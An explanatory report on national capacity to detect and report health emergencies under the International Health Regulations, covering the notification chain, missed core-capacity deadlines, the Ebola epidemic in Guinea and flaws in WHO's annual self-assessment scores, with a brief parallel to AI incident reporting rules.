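# National capacity to detect health emergencies under the International Health Regulations, and the lesson for AI incident reporting

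## The duty to report an outbreak and the ability to notice one

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the treaty that governs how countries deal with diseases and other health threats that could cross their borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, administers them, and the yearly meeting of its member states, the World Health Assembly, adopts and amends them. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the organisation's own overview, they bind 196 countries, known as States Parties. These are WHO's 194 member states plus the Holy See and Liechtenstein. (Whether the United States is still a member depends on whom one asks. WHO treats the American notice of withdrawal, with a stated effective date of 22 January 2026, as pending before its governing bodies, while the Dutch Treaty Database's *Constitution of the World Health Organisation*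 has the membership ending on that day.)

The International Health Regulations require each State Party to tell WHO about any outbreak that might threaten other countries. They also require it to have the surveillance, laboratories and staff to notice such an outbreak. Health officials call these minimum abilities core capacities, and an annex to the Regulations lists them. The reporting deadline is set in hours, but a country cannot report an outbreak it has not noticed, and such an outbreak can spread for weeks before the deadline begins.

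### From three diseases to any dangerous event

The 1969 Regulations covered six diseases. Amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to the Pan American Health Organization's summary, *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A government that found one of these diseases had to notify WHO, but it had almost no other surveillance duties. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006) lists the weaknesses of this arrangement. WHO could use only information from governments, the rules contained no plan for building up surveillance, and member states did not reliably comply, partly because they feared the political and economic consequences of announcing an outbreak.

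In 1995 the World Health Assembly called for a thorough revision of the International Health Regulations, because travel and trade were growing and new infections kept appearing. WHO considered having states report syndromes (patterns of symptoms), but dropped the idea when pilot studies found that it did not work. By April 2002, a WHO working draft, *Core Requirements in Public Health Surveillance and Response*, proposed instead that states notify WHO of every health emergency of international concern, whatever the disease. Every member state would also need to be able to detect unusual illness in all its communities. The reasoning was that if a state stops an outbreak where it starts, other states need fewer restrictions at their borders.

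The idea of a duty to notice outbreaks is older than severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), but SARS made it urgent. This new viral pneumonia emerged in southern China in late 2002 and reached more than two dozen countries in 2003. The Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS, and Chinese authorities knew of the outbreak weeks before they told WHO. Governments had already been working slowly on a revision of the Regulations for eight years, and after SARS they finished it in two. The World Health Assembly adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they entered into force in June 2007.

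The 2005 text replaced the closed list of diseases with a broad definition. "Disease" now means any illness or medical condition, whatever its source, that could significantly harm people, so illness from a chemical leak or a deliberate release counts as well as illness from a virus. WHO also gained the right to act on unofficial reports. *Global Public Health Security*, a 2007 article, also counts the core capacities among the innovations. In the resolution adopting the text, the Assembly urged members to help developing countries build those capacities on request (reprinted in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, 2006). Governments evidently knew from the start that many states could not yet meet their new obligations.

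WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) when an extraordinary event puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The Director-General declared one on 17 May 2026, after Ebola had crossed from the Democratic Republic of the Congo into Uganda (APA News, *WHO chief calls for new global health architecture amid crisis*, 2026). Hamblion (2023), in *IHR Operational Processes*, counted 4,861 events that came to WHO between 2007 and 2022 and only seven PHEICs, or roughly one for every 700 events. States must report events that *may* amount to a PHEIC, so they are not meant to wait until they are sure.

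### The chain from an event to a notification

A notification is the last in a series of steps, most of which happen locally within the country. The process begins with an event, which WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* define as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". For example, ten people in one village might fall ill with a fever. A nurse, a village health worker or a laboratory technician then has to notice. Besides seeing the patients, the nurse needs some idea of how much illness is normal for the place and the season, a suspicion that this is more, and a person to call.

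District or provincial officials then check that the cases are real, look for others, and arrange for a laboratory to test samples, since an unfamiliar disease may at first look like a common one. If the event seems urgent, they pass what they know to the national level.

National officials judge the event with a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Four diseases leave no room for judgement: a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or human influenza from a new subtype always goes to WHO. For other events the officials work through four questions:

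- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A state must notify if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. For diseases on a further list, a single case obliges officials to work through the questions but does not by itself require notification. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* describes an early trial in which British investigators applied a draft of the instrument to 30 events from the 2003 surveillance bulletin for England and Wales. Under the draft, 12 events were reportable, including every event that the investigators considered a potential public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

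That is encouraging for the instrument, but the trial used events that a well-equipped surveillance system had already found and written up. Officials can also answer the same questions differently. *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* (Talwar and Kirk, 2026) cites a 2011 experiment in which national offices read about fictitious outbreaks and did not always agree with one another or with an expert panel about which ones to notify.

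A state sends urgent messages to WHO through its National Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at all times. The Focal Point also gathers information from other parts of government and passes WHO's messages on to them. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* explains that Focal Points are centres, not individual people. In Britain the Focal Point is the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which takes calls around the clock. Under UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the agency also leads the assessment of events.

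The 2024 amendments added a second body, the National IHR Authority. According to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities in WHO’s Western Pacific* (Xiao, Khut and colleagues, 2025), the Authority drives policy and resources, while the Focal Point concentrates on communication. A Focal Point can do its own job perfectly and still have nothing to report, because it depends on clinics, laboratories and district offices for information.

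### When the clock starts

The best-known deadline in the Regulations is 24 hours. According to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the state assesses the event, then notifies WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The core capacities separately require national officials to be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours. Both periods begin after information has reached officials, not when the first person falls ill.

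Suppose an infection starts to spread on 1 March, and clinics treat the patients for malaria until a doctor raises the alarm on 10 April. The report reaches the capital the same day, officials finish their assessment on 12 April, and the Focal Point notifies WHO on 13 April. The state has met its deadlines, even though WHO learns of the outbreak 43 days after it began. If the doctor never raises the alarm, the state still misses no reporting deadline, because the 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts only after officials have assessed the event. The state may well be in breach of its separate duty to build the core capacities, but nobody can tell that from the absence of a notification.

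During the negotiations over the latest amendments, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed tightening the rule by putting a 48-hour limit on assessment in the article on notification itself, and Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar, according to a compilation by WHO (2023). The article that the Assembly adopted has no such limit. The proposals would have made no difference to an unnoticed outbreak, because the 48 hours would have started only when the Focal Point received the information.

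WHO has more recently promoted a target that starts with the outbreak itself. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to get the first response under way. Applying it requires a record of when each event began, which even a rich country may not have readily available. Talwar and Kirk reviewed 967 entries in the Australian Focal Point's incident system for 2014 to 2023. From the system, they could see when the Focal Point heard about an event, but not when the event began, when someone detected it or when the response started. They also could not tell which events Australia had passed on to WHO's regional office.

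### Three reasons for silence

If a country reports nothing to WHO for a year, it may have had no outbreak, failed to notice one, or noticed one and concealed it. WHO cannot tell which from the absence of reports alone.

Fewer reports can mean that fewer events occurred. Australia's Focal Point recorded 171 events in 2020 and 19 in 2021, and Talwar and Kirk think travel restrictions and lockdowns probably explain the fall. That seems right, since much of the office's ordinary work concerns travellers with tuberculosis or measles. But a health system busy with COVID-19 might also have looked less hard for everything else, so the counts alone are not enough to determine how much of the fall was real.

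Governments have a motive to conceal outbreaks because reporting them can reduce trade and travel. The 2005 revision made concealment harder by letting WHO act on information from other sources, such as journalists, doctors and aid workers, instead of depending on governments. According to Hamblion, WHO staff scan about 60,000 pieces of information in an average month, pick out about 1,000 relevant signals, and identify some 35 new events. When a rumour points to a possible PHEIC, WHO asks the government concerned to verify it, and the government must reply within 24 hours. In 2022, 66% of the replies arrived within 24 to 48 hours.

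This helps much less when the state has failed to notice an outbreak, because a rumour also depends on someone seeing that something is wrong. It does help when a local doctor or reporter notices before the ministry does, as can happen in countries with weak surveillance. Every state must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about evidence from imported or exported cases of a health risk abroad. A hospital in one country may therefore discover an outbreak in another, but by then the disease has already crossed a border, which the Regulations are meant to prevent.

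Real cases can mix these causes. A district officer who fears blame may withhold a report, leaving the ministry in the capital unaware of the outbreak. Officials may also see an outbreak but judge, wrongly and in good faith, that it doesn't meet the criteria. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* treats inability and unwillingness as separate threats to the system. Before the Regulations entered into force, it predicted that weakness at the local and district levels would limit detection more than weakness at the national level.

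Failure to detect an outbreak and failure to report one need different remedies. Shaming a government will not produce a diagnosis if the country has no working laboratory, and a new laboratory does little when the government is determined to hide its results.

Because the lack of a report doesn't show why a state didn't report, WHO and governments also try to measure the core capacities directly. Each state must score itself every year on 15 capacities, from 1 to 5, through State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting (SPAR), as Xiao and colleagues describe. In a voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a state's own experts and an outside team review its capacities together, according to KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.*

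The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. Governments are adopting rules that require frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) to report AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm or exceeds its authorisation in a way that could cause harm. If the reporting deadline runs only from when the developer learns of an incident, a developer that monitors its systems poorly will have little to report. A government that cannot check for itself will then be unable to tell a company that had no incidents from one that missed or hid them. It may be in a worse position than a health ministry, because an outbreak brings patients to clinics where outsiders can see them, while the traces of an AI incident may be in one company's logs.

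## What the Regulations require and how states missed the deadlines

The duty to build core capacities rests on Articles 5 and 13 of the International Health Regulations and on Annex 1. Article 5 covers the capacity to detect, assess, notify and report events, and Article 13 the capacity to respond to them. States had to have these capacities as soon as possible, and at the latest five years after the Regulations entered into force for them. Bartolini (2020), in *The Failure of ‘Core Capacities’ Under the WHO International Health Regulations*, dates the entry into force to 15 June 2007, so for nearly every state the deadline was 15 June 2012. (Some accounts give 2008 as the year of entry into force. That does not fit the June 2012 deadline, which WHO's own documents use.)

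Just over a fifth of states declared in 2012 that they had met the requirements. By the end of 2015, after two rounds of extensions, the share had risen only to about a third.

### What must exist in the village, the capital and the port

Part A of Annex 1 covers surveillance and response inside the country, and it divides the work among three levels.

- In local communities, health workers must be able to detect illness or death above what is normal for the time and place, in every part of the country. They must report it at once and begin the first control measures.
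- At the intermediate level, usually a district or province, officials must be able to confirm such reports, support the control measures or add to them, and pass urgent events on to the national level.
- At the national level, officials must be able to assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours and, where the event is notifiable, to notify WHO immediately.

The national level also needs the means to respond. Bartolini's list includes specialised staff, laboratory analysis of samples, equipment and transport, and a national emergency response plan. Officials also need a direct link to senior people who can quickly approve control measures.

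The local requirement does not depend on a diagnosis, since a village health worker can report an unusual number of funerals without knowing the cause. But it is the hardest part of the annex to meet, because it applies everywhere in the country. The 48-hour limit is much easier to meet, since it applies to a few officials who already have a report.

Part B covers designated airports, ports and land crossings. They must have a space away from other travellers where staff can interview someone who may be infected, and they must be able to assess suspect travellers and, if necessary, quarantine them, preferably off site. Each also needs a coordinator and contact points in the agencies concerned. Bartolini traces these requirements to the sanitary conventions of the nineteenth century and to the 1969 Regulations, whereas Part A was new in 2005. An inspector can check that an airport has an interview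 room, though the room is of little use until an infected person travels. It is much harder to establish whether anybody would notice a cluster of deaths in a remote district.

Annex 1 does not specify how many laboratories or trained investigators a country needs, or how many villages may lie outside the surveillance system before the state is in breach. Bartolini regards this imprecision as one of the main defects of the arrangement. WHO tried to remedy it with a checklist, first issued in 2010 and revised in 2013. Its concrete items included having staff trained to ship infectious substances under international transport rules and being able to refer ten hazardous specimens a year to national reference laboratories.

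The checklist was guidance, however, and the form states now use for their yearly scores leaves out much of the checklist's detail. Bartolini thinks this happened partly because so many states fell short, which discouraged WHO from setting strict criteria that would have exposed them further. If he is right, poor compliance has helped keep the standard vague, which makes it harder to prove that a state has not complied.

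### What the 2024 amendments changed

The World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and they entered into force for most states on 19 September 2025. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), Article 5 now requires states to have core capacities to prevent events as well as to detect and report them. Article 13 now covers preparation as well as response, and it expressly includes "fragile and humanitarian settings". That wording matters, at least on paper, because states had cited wars and disasters among their reasons for needing more time.

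Annex 1 grew accordingly. Local services must now prepare to provide the care an emergency would require, and must involve communities in the preparations. The higher levels must be able to communicate about risks, including by countering misinformation.

The amended Article 5 keeps the old deadline and sets no new one for the added duties. Read literally, it gives a state that joined in 2007 until 2012 to build a capacity for prevention that the article did not require until 2025. States presumably understand the new duties as taking effect now.

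The new National IHR Authority can be the National Focal Point or a separate entity, and each state must adjust its laws or administration where necessary. Its creation addresses years of complaints that Focal Points could respond to WHO but lacked the standing to make other ministries act.

Some of the smaller changes concern events that nobody yet understands. Under Article 8, a state with too little information to complete the assessment in Annex 2 *should* now keep WHO advised, where the earlier wording was *may*. Article 10 changed in the same way. If a state declines WHO's offer to help assess an event, and the risk is large enough, WHO *should* now share what it knows with other states. "Should" is weaker than the "shall" of Articles 5 and 13, so these changes encourage early contact without quite requiring it.

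The amendments also created a committee of all States Parties to oversee implementation. Its role is to advise and assist, and it cannot punish a state. In the resolution adopting the amendments, the World Health Assembly asked for the committee to hold its first meeting within a year of their entry into force, which means by 19 September 2026. Under the same resolution, the Assembly is to review how the amended Regulations are working during its eightieth session, due in 2027.

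WHO lists the 2024 amendments as applying to 182 of the 196 States Parties. The United States is an exception because it rejected them in July 2025. Four other states still had a longer waiting period because they had rejected the 2022 amendments that shortened it. For those four, the 2024 text was due to take effect on 19 September 2026 unless they rejected it by 19 March that year, and the total may have risen since WHO published its figure. States not bound by the new text are still bound by the older version of Articles 5 and 13.

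### A duty of result or a duty of care

Lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a particular outcome, and trying is no defence. An obligation of conduct, also called due diligence, requires reasonable care, so a state that has taken such care is not in breach merely because harm occurs.

Bartolini finds both kinds of obligation in Annex 1. A national response plan, laboratories, facilities at ports and the appointment of coordinators are obligations of result, because on the deadline they either exist or do not. The capacity to determine quickly which measures will stop a disease from spreading is an obligation of conduct, since no government can guarantee success against something so uncertain. The second kind depends on the first, because without the institutions that the plan and the laboratories provide,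 a state could not exercise due diligence in detecting and reporting events.

On Bartolini's analysis, a country can violate the Regulations without missing an outbreak, and missing one does not by itself prove a violation. Suppose two countries each overlook an outbreak of viral fever for six weeks. The first has built its laboratories and trained its district officers, but the doctors who saw the first patients made an understandable mistake. It has probably broken no obligation. The second never built a laboratory, so it is in breach and would have been even if nobody had fallen ill.

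Some of the lawyers whom Bartolini cites describe Articles 5 and 13 as unconditional, which would mean that poverty does not excuse a state from meeting them. Rich and poor states have the same list of capacities and the same deadline, whereas some other areas of international law give developing countries easier terms. The argument for equal treatment is that an outbreak anywhere can threaten everyone, so exempting the weakest states would leave gaps where coverage is most needed. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is less strict, because it asks states to take progressive steps towards controlling epidemic disease.

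Bartolini suggests borrowing an idea from human rights law and treating the core capacities as a complex obligation that states fulfil progressively. He points out that the Regulations allowed states to postpone the deadline and that Annex 1 combines different kinds of duties. This reading fits the early years fairly well, but it fits less well after 2016, when the last postponements ran out and the treaty allowed no further extensions.

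### Help without an amount and a breach without a penalty

The Regulations demand a lot of poor states but do not place an equally firm duty on rich states to help them, which makes those demands harder to defend. Under Article 44, states undertake to collaborate with one another "to the extent possible" in building capacities and finding the money for them. The article does not specify an amount or which states should pay, and it does not oblige a government to respond to a particular request. Bartolini quotes an earlier legal analysis that called it a "weak obligation on financial and technical assistance". It is therefore close to impossible to show that a rich country has broken Article 44, even though one can show that a poor country has no reference laboratory.

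WHO's duty is a little firmer, since Article 5 requires it to assist states that ask. But nearly 80% of its budget came from voluntary contributions when Bartolini wrote, and donors had earmarked much of that money. The Group of Seven promised at four separate meetings to support 76 countries in building their core capacities. According to a monitoring board whose report Bartolini cites, its members did not check whether the support had arrived. The 2024 amendments added a mechanism to coordinate financing, but Article 44 still does not require anyone to pay a particular sum.

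A state that fails to build its core capacities faces no penalty under the Regulations. Bartolini notes that nobody debates the yearly self-assessments with the government concerned or visits the country to check them. A state also faces no adverse consequences if it submits its report late, incomplete or not at all. He cites legal scholars who attribute this to governments' wish to protect their sovereignty on politically sensitive matters. That is surely a large part of the explanation, since the governments that would face scrutiny also write the rules.

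There are also practical reasons to avoid sanctions. Fining a country that cannot afford laboratories would leave it with even less money for them, and restricting its trade would cause the kind of disruption the Regulations exist to prevent. Scrutiny can still be useful, and it does not require sanctions. Bartolini proposed that the Assembly rewrite Annex 1 with measurable standards, and that outside experts evaluate every state every four or five years. He also wanted states that fell short to produce a plan with milestones, and donors to tie their assistance to it. The 2024 amendments did not make external evaluation compulsory or add the numerical standards he wanted to Annex 1.

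### June 2012

At the first deadline, 42 of 193 states declared that they had met the requirements, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015), which contains the report of an expert committee on the extensions. The committee left out three states that joined after June 2007 and so had later deadlines. *Lessons learnt from implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Suthar, Allen and colleagues, 2017) gives 42 of 192. Both work out to 22%. WHO's figures do not support accounts that put the share below 20%, since it would be 21% even if all 196 of today's parties were counted. The 42 states assessed themselves, so the number that actually had the capacities may have been smaller.

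Another 118 states took a two-year extension, to June 2014. To get it under Article 5, a state only had to report to WHO that it had a justified need and an implementation plan. The remaining 33 states neither declared success nor obtained an extension. Bartolini counts 38 that failed to report, but that would bring the total across the three groups to 198 states, so the categories must overlap or one of the counts must come from a different date.

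Whether a state took an extension is a poor guide to how weak its capacities were. In the Americas, 29 of 35 states took one, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2013), which also gives each country's own scores. Cuba took an extension although it had given itself at least 93% on every capacity. Chile did not, although it had given itself only 20% for human resources and 23% for chemical events. Cuba may have been more cautious than Chile, or the two governments may have understood the deadline differently.

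### The capacities that lagged

PAHO's figures also show where the countries of the region thought they were furthest behind. For each capacity, the table gives the average score across the 31 states that submitted a report and the number of states whose extension plans identified a need for action.

| Capacity | Average score, Americas (%) | States with a need for action |
|---|---|---|
| Zoonotic events (diseases from animals) | 83 | 16 |
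| Surveillance | 82 | 25 |
| Laboratory | 79 | 24 |
| Response | 78 | 27 |
| Food safety events | 75 | 16 |
| Coordination | 70 | 26 |
| Points of entry | 65 | 25 |
| Risk communication | 65 | 20 |
| Legislation and policy | 64 | 26 |
| Human resources | 57 | 25 |
| Preparedness | 55 | 21 |
| Chemical events | 48 | 21 |
| Radiation emergencies | 41 | 21 |

Chemical and radiation emergencies come last, which makes sense because they require equipment and expertise that health ministries seldom have. Surveillance has the second-highest average, at 82%, yet 25 of the 29 states with extensions saw a need to work on it. A state can truthfully report that it has a surveillance unit, a list of diseases and a weekly bulletin while knowing that large parts of the country send in nothing. The high average is therefore weaker evidence that states can detect outbreaks than it appears.

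Other regions reported similar problems. WHO's *Accelerating Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2013) summarises regional meetings that WHO and its partners held between July 2012 and February 2013 to find out what countries still needed. Participants repeatedly named early detection as a priority, particularly event-based surveillance, which picks up unusual events from rumours, clinicians, communities and the media instead of counting cases of listed diseases. Their countries also lacked trained staff, suitable laws and reliable laboratories. In every region, having to communicate in English was an obstacle.

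The shortfall extended beyond poor countries. Twenty-one states in WHO's European region had asked for an extension by February 2013, as had every member of the South-East Asia region. Small Pacific islands struggled to sustain specialist services for tiny, scattered populations. At meetings in Lusaka and Yaoundé in December 2012, African countries named points of entry, surveillance and response as their most urgent needs.

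### Three months in Guinea

The first known patient of the West African Ebola epidemic was a small child who fell ill and died in the village of Meliandou in southern Guinea in December 2013, a year after those meetings. Health workers mistook the early cases for more familiar diseases, and laboratory scientists identified the virus about three months later, in March 2014. Before the end of that month, neighbouring Liberia had also confirmed cases. WHO's Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern on 8 August 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

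Even a government with all its core capacities might not have caught the disease in the second week, because doctors in Guinea had no experience of Ebola outbreaks in their country and the illness begins much like malaria. But Annex 1 was written for this situation. Its local standard concerns deaths above the expected level, whatever their cause, so that an unfamiliar disease should raise an alarm before anyone can name it.

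Ebola circulated unrecognised from December 2013 to March 2014, entirely within the period of the first extension. A state that held an extension had until June 2014 to build its core capacities, so it could fail to detect the start of the largest Ebola epidemic on record without having missed its deadline. The extension gave governments more time to comply, but people who depended on the missing capacities went without them in the meantime.

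### The second extension

States that needed time beyond June 2014 faced stricter conditions, at least formally. The Regulations allowed a second extension only in "exceptional circumstances" and left the decision to the Director-General, on the advice of an expert committee. According to PAHO, the criteria WHO proposed required a state to apply in writing four months ahead and explain what had prevented it from building the capacities. The state also had to submit a new plan setting out the gaps, progress so far, next steps with dates, and the cost, including how much it would pay from its own budget.

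The committee met in Geneva on 13 and 14 November 2014, in the middle of the epidemic. WHO told its 13 members that 64 states now reported meeting the minimum standards, 81 (42%) had asked for a second extension, claiming exceptional circumstances, and 48 (25%) had not communicated their intentions.

States gave a wide range of reasons. Some simply asked for more time, or cited a lack of money or staff. One wrote of mass vaccination campaigns that competed for resources, another of emergencies caused by three decades of conflict, and a third of a military and political crisis that had disorganised its health system at every level. Others pointed to natural disasters, their small size or the circumstances of overseas territories. Many of these difficulties were real, and some were plainly beyond a health ministry's power to resolve. But two more years were unlikely to be enough for a country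 that had been through thirty years of conflict.

The committee's own list of obstacles was more critical of governments. Focal Points lacked authority, trained staff kept leaving, and other ministries regarded the Regulations as the health ministry's responsibility. States invested little of their own money, and there was "limited international solidarity" with the weakest of them. The committee also observed that attention had gone to extending deadlines instead of expanding capacities.

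Suthar and colleagues reached similar conclusions by reviewing 51 articles, published between 2007 and 2015, on how 77 countries had carried out the Regulations. Recurring themes were sustained political commitment and the need to adapt global requirements to local conditions and to measure progress from a baseline. They also noted that the Regulations describe what countries must achieve, but that little was known about how to achieve it. Only 14 of the 77 countries were in Africa, so evidence was limited for the continent where the Ebola epidemic had just shown how important it was to carry out the Regulations.

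The committee recommended a second extension for every state that had asked for one and for any state that asked later. The Director-General would note whether each state had supplied a plan and whether the plan was adequate, but the extension did not depend on either, so the condition of exceptional circumstances had no practical effect.

Because every state that applied for an extension received one, the extensions put no pressure on governments, and they gave other countries no information about whether the applicant could detect an outbreak. Refusing them would not have produced any laboratories, however, and the correspondence gave WHO an occasion to discuss the gaps with each government. The committee seems to have recognised the weakness of the extensions. It found that the information in states' self-assessments varied in quality and reliability, and it urged WHO to go beyond "implementation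 checklists". It wanted thorough reviews of how countries had handled real outbreaks, and it asked WHO to develop options for voluntary evaluation by outside experts, which followed in 2016.

The second extension did little to help more countries meet the requirements. Suthar and colleagues report that 127 of 192 countries had still not met all of them at the end of 2015. The other 65 had, which was one more than the committee had counted in November 2014.

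The extensions ended in June 2016. The month before, the Director-General had acknowledged that "these capacities have not been established in many countries", but, as Bartolini notes, did not name the states concerned. The treaty provided for no further step against them. States without the capacities no longer even had to produce an implementation plan, because the plan had been a condition of obtaining an extension.

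## How states score themselves each year

Article 54 of the International Health Regulations requires each State Party to report to the World Health Assembly on how it is carrying them out. In 2008 the Assembly made these reports annual, and since 2010 states have scored their own core capacities in a questionnaire. The current version, SPAR, is the only compulsory part of WHO's system for monitoring the Regulations (Elhakim, Hamid and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*).

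### From the form to a percentage

Collection of states' answers starts in the second half of the year, and WHO's Ethiopia office encourages governments to begin in the middle of the year (WHO Ethiopia, 2025). The National Focal Point, or another officer the government designates, enters the answers on a WHO website. According to WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool* (2021), the officer also records whether one official compiled the report or several sectors did, and whether they consulted by email, in a virtual meeting or face to face. The listed sectors include human and animal health, finance, transport, radiation safety and foreign affairs.

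A state can therefore submit a valid report that one person in the health ministry wrote alone. That person is unlikely to know how ready the country is for a chemical spill, or whether vets pass on news of sick animals. Practice seems to be improving, as WHO put the participation of different sectors at 76% for 2023, up six percentage points from the year before.

The deadline is the end of February. WHO then reviews the answers with its regional and country offices and compiles a global report for the Assembly in May. The website automatically checks for data entry mistakes, but these checks cannot detect scores that are too generous.

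The form has 35 indicators, and for each one the state picks the level from 1 to 5 that best describes it. WHO converts the levels into percentages:

- An indicator's score is its level divided by five, so level 3 gives 60%.
- A capacity's score is the average of its indicators. If a capacity has two indicators, at levels 3 and 4, its score is (60 + 80) / 2 = 70%.
- The national score is the average of the 15 capacities.

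A state gets 20% for level 1, even though on many indicators level 1 means that what is being measured does not exist or is still under development. A slide from the American National Academies labels 20% as "no capacity". A state scores zero only if it selects no level. For most purposes the scale therefore starts at 20%, and 60% is its midpoint.

The rules can also make a state look weaker than it is. A state may choose a level only if it has everything listed at that level and all lower levels. Suppose it meets all the conditions of levels 1, 3, 4 and 5 but lacks one item at level 2. It must choose level 1, which gives it a score of 20%. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005) SPAR second edition (IHR SPAR 2021- )* defines the average score as the percentage of attributes a state has attained, but this state scores 20% despite having attained nearly all of them.

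### What the levels mean

The levels for two of the indicators that matter most for noticing an outbreak are, in substance, as follows.

| Level | Score | Early-warning surveillance | Laboratory testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | Guidelines exist on paper only. Surveillance functions, but without systematic immediate or weekly reporting. | Tests for antigens and antibodies, with quality assurance |
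| 3 | 60% | Officials apply the guidelines at national level, and the system provides immediate and weekly reports. | Genetic tests such as PCR, bacterial cultures, and access to sequencing |
| 4 | 80% | The same, at national and intermediate levels | Some basic sequencing as well, and tests for all endemic and priority diseases |
| 5 | 100% | The same, at local level too, with regular reviews and updates | Identification of unknown and highly dangerous pathogens as well |

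The 20-point gap between level 4 and level 5 understates the difference in a state's ability to detect outbreaks. Annex 1 requires health workers in every part of the country to notice unusual illness, yet a state can score 80% for early warning when its guidelines operate only at the national and provincial levels. It can also score 80% for testing when its laboratories can identify every disease on its own priority list but no unfamiliar ones. A state with both gaps scores 80% on both indicators, yet it is least able to catch an outbreak of a new virus in a remote village.

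States may count tests that foreign laboratories do for them under a referral arrangement. This is sensible for a small island if the samples reach the laboratory. Sample transport is a separate indicator, and a state at level 2 may be able to move samples for only some priority diseases and no further than the district boundary.

Most of the levels describe whether a guideline or procedure exists and how far down the administration it reaches. Neither of the two surveillance indicators measures how long officials took to notice last year's outbreaks or how many they missed. The indicator for the use of health services is more concrete because it uses the number of outpatient visits per person per year. Fewer than one visit means level 1, and level 3 requires at least two. This number is also somewhat relevant to detection, because clinics cannot detect illness in people who do not visit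 them.

The officer also reports whether the country held a simulation exercise or reviewed its response to a real emergency that year. Such exercises and reviews would be better evidence of whether the system works, but they do not enter the formula directly. States can choose to send the findings to WHO, for its internal use only.

### Three versions of the questionnaire

States used the original questionnaire from 2010 to 2017, so the percentages that American states gave themselves around the first deadline come from that version. In October 2015 a WHO consultation considered how to monitor the capacities better. According to Legge (2025), it recommended adding external evaluations, simulations and reviews of past emergencies, but it kept the self-assessment.

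WHO revised the form in 2018 and gave it its present name. This first edition, used until 2020, had 13 capacities and 24 indicators. The second edition, in use since 2021, drew on the early experience of COVID-19 and has 15 capacities and 35 indicators. The World Bank's *Indicator*, which describes the related United Nations development measure, gives the older list of capacities. The two additions since then are financing, which was previously grouped with legislation, and infection prevention and control, which is new.

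These changes make long-term trends unreliable. WHO advises caution in comparing scores from different versions, and adds that states interpret even the same version differently. If a country's score fell from 70% in 2017 to 60% in 2021, its laboratories may have got worse or the questions become harder.

### How an average hides a gap

A state that scored 80% on 14 capacities and 40% on laboratories would have a national score of (14 × 80 + 40) / 15, or about 77%. If it had also scored 80% on laboratories, its national score would be 80%, so the 40-point gap in laboratories lowers the national score by less than three points.

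The gap could matter enormously for detection. The country is at level 2 on every laboratory indicator, which means it can run antibody tests but may be unable to move samples out of some districts, and nobody applies its written quality standards. A district officer may report a cluster of deaths promptly and still wait weeks to learn the cause. Good risk communication and well-equipped ports keep the average up, but they cannot make up for weak laboratories, because samples still have to go through a laboratory.

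The same thing can happen within a single capacity. Surveillance has two indicators, one for early warning and one for managing events after detection. A state at level 2 on the first and level 4 on the second scores 60% for surveillance. It has a good procedure for handling reports but no system that reliably produces them.

The weights are also rather arbitrary. Each capacity counts for a fifteenth of the national score, however many indicators it has. Laboratories have five indicators and radiation emergencies have one, so moving up one level on radiation raises the score as much as moving up one level on all five laboratory indicators. The easiest way to raise the score is therefore not necessarily to improve early warning.

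WHO could reduce the problem by publishing each state's lowest capacity score next to its average. The separate capacity scores are already online, but readers have to look for them.

### The latest scores

Almost every state now submits the form. For 2025, 191 of 197 parties did so, according to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account of the papers before the May 2026 Assembly. WHO has usually counted 196 parties, but the share is 97% either way. For 2023, 194 of 196 parties submitted the form, which WHO called the highest rate since 2010.

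It is harder to learn from these reports what the forms contained. The Director-General's report to the 2024 Assembly gave no global or regional average score and referred readers to the online portal. Ramakrishnan complains that the 2026 report gave no trends for the various capacities. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked in a statement to the same Assembly which core capacities had improved that year. According to People's Health Movement's *PHM daily briefing of the WHO 79th WHA Meeting* (2026), India spoke of persistent gaps in core capacities and their funding, and Ecuador called for stronger capacities and sustainable resources.

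Studies of two of WHO's six regions give some idea of the scores themselves. In the Western Pacific, Xiao and colleagues report that the average rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022 and then fell to 66% in 2023. This looks like progress followed by a setback, but the number of states reporting also changed. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the fall may have come from low-scoring Pacific islands that reported in 2023 and not the year before. Their country scores allow a simple check, which is to average only the states that have a score for all three years. (They count 19 such states, but their table has three scores for only 18.)

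| Year | States reporting | Average of all of them (%) | Average of the same 18 states (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22 | 68 | 71 |
| 2022 | 19 | 72 | 72 |
| 2023 | 26 | 66 | 72 |

Among the same 18 states the average barely moved. The apparent setback came almost entirely from the wider reporting, which was an improvement.

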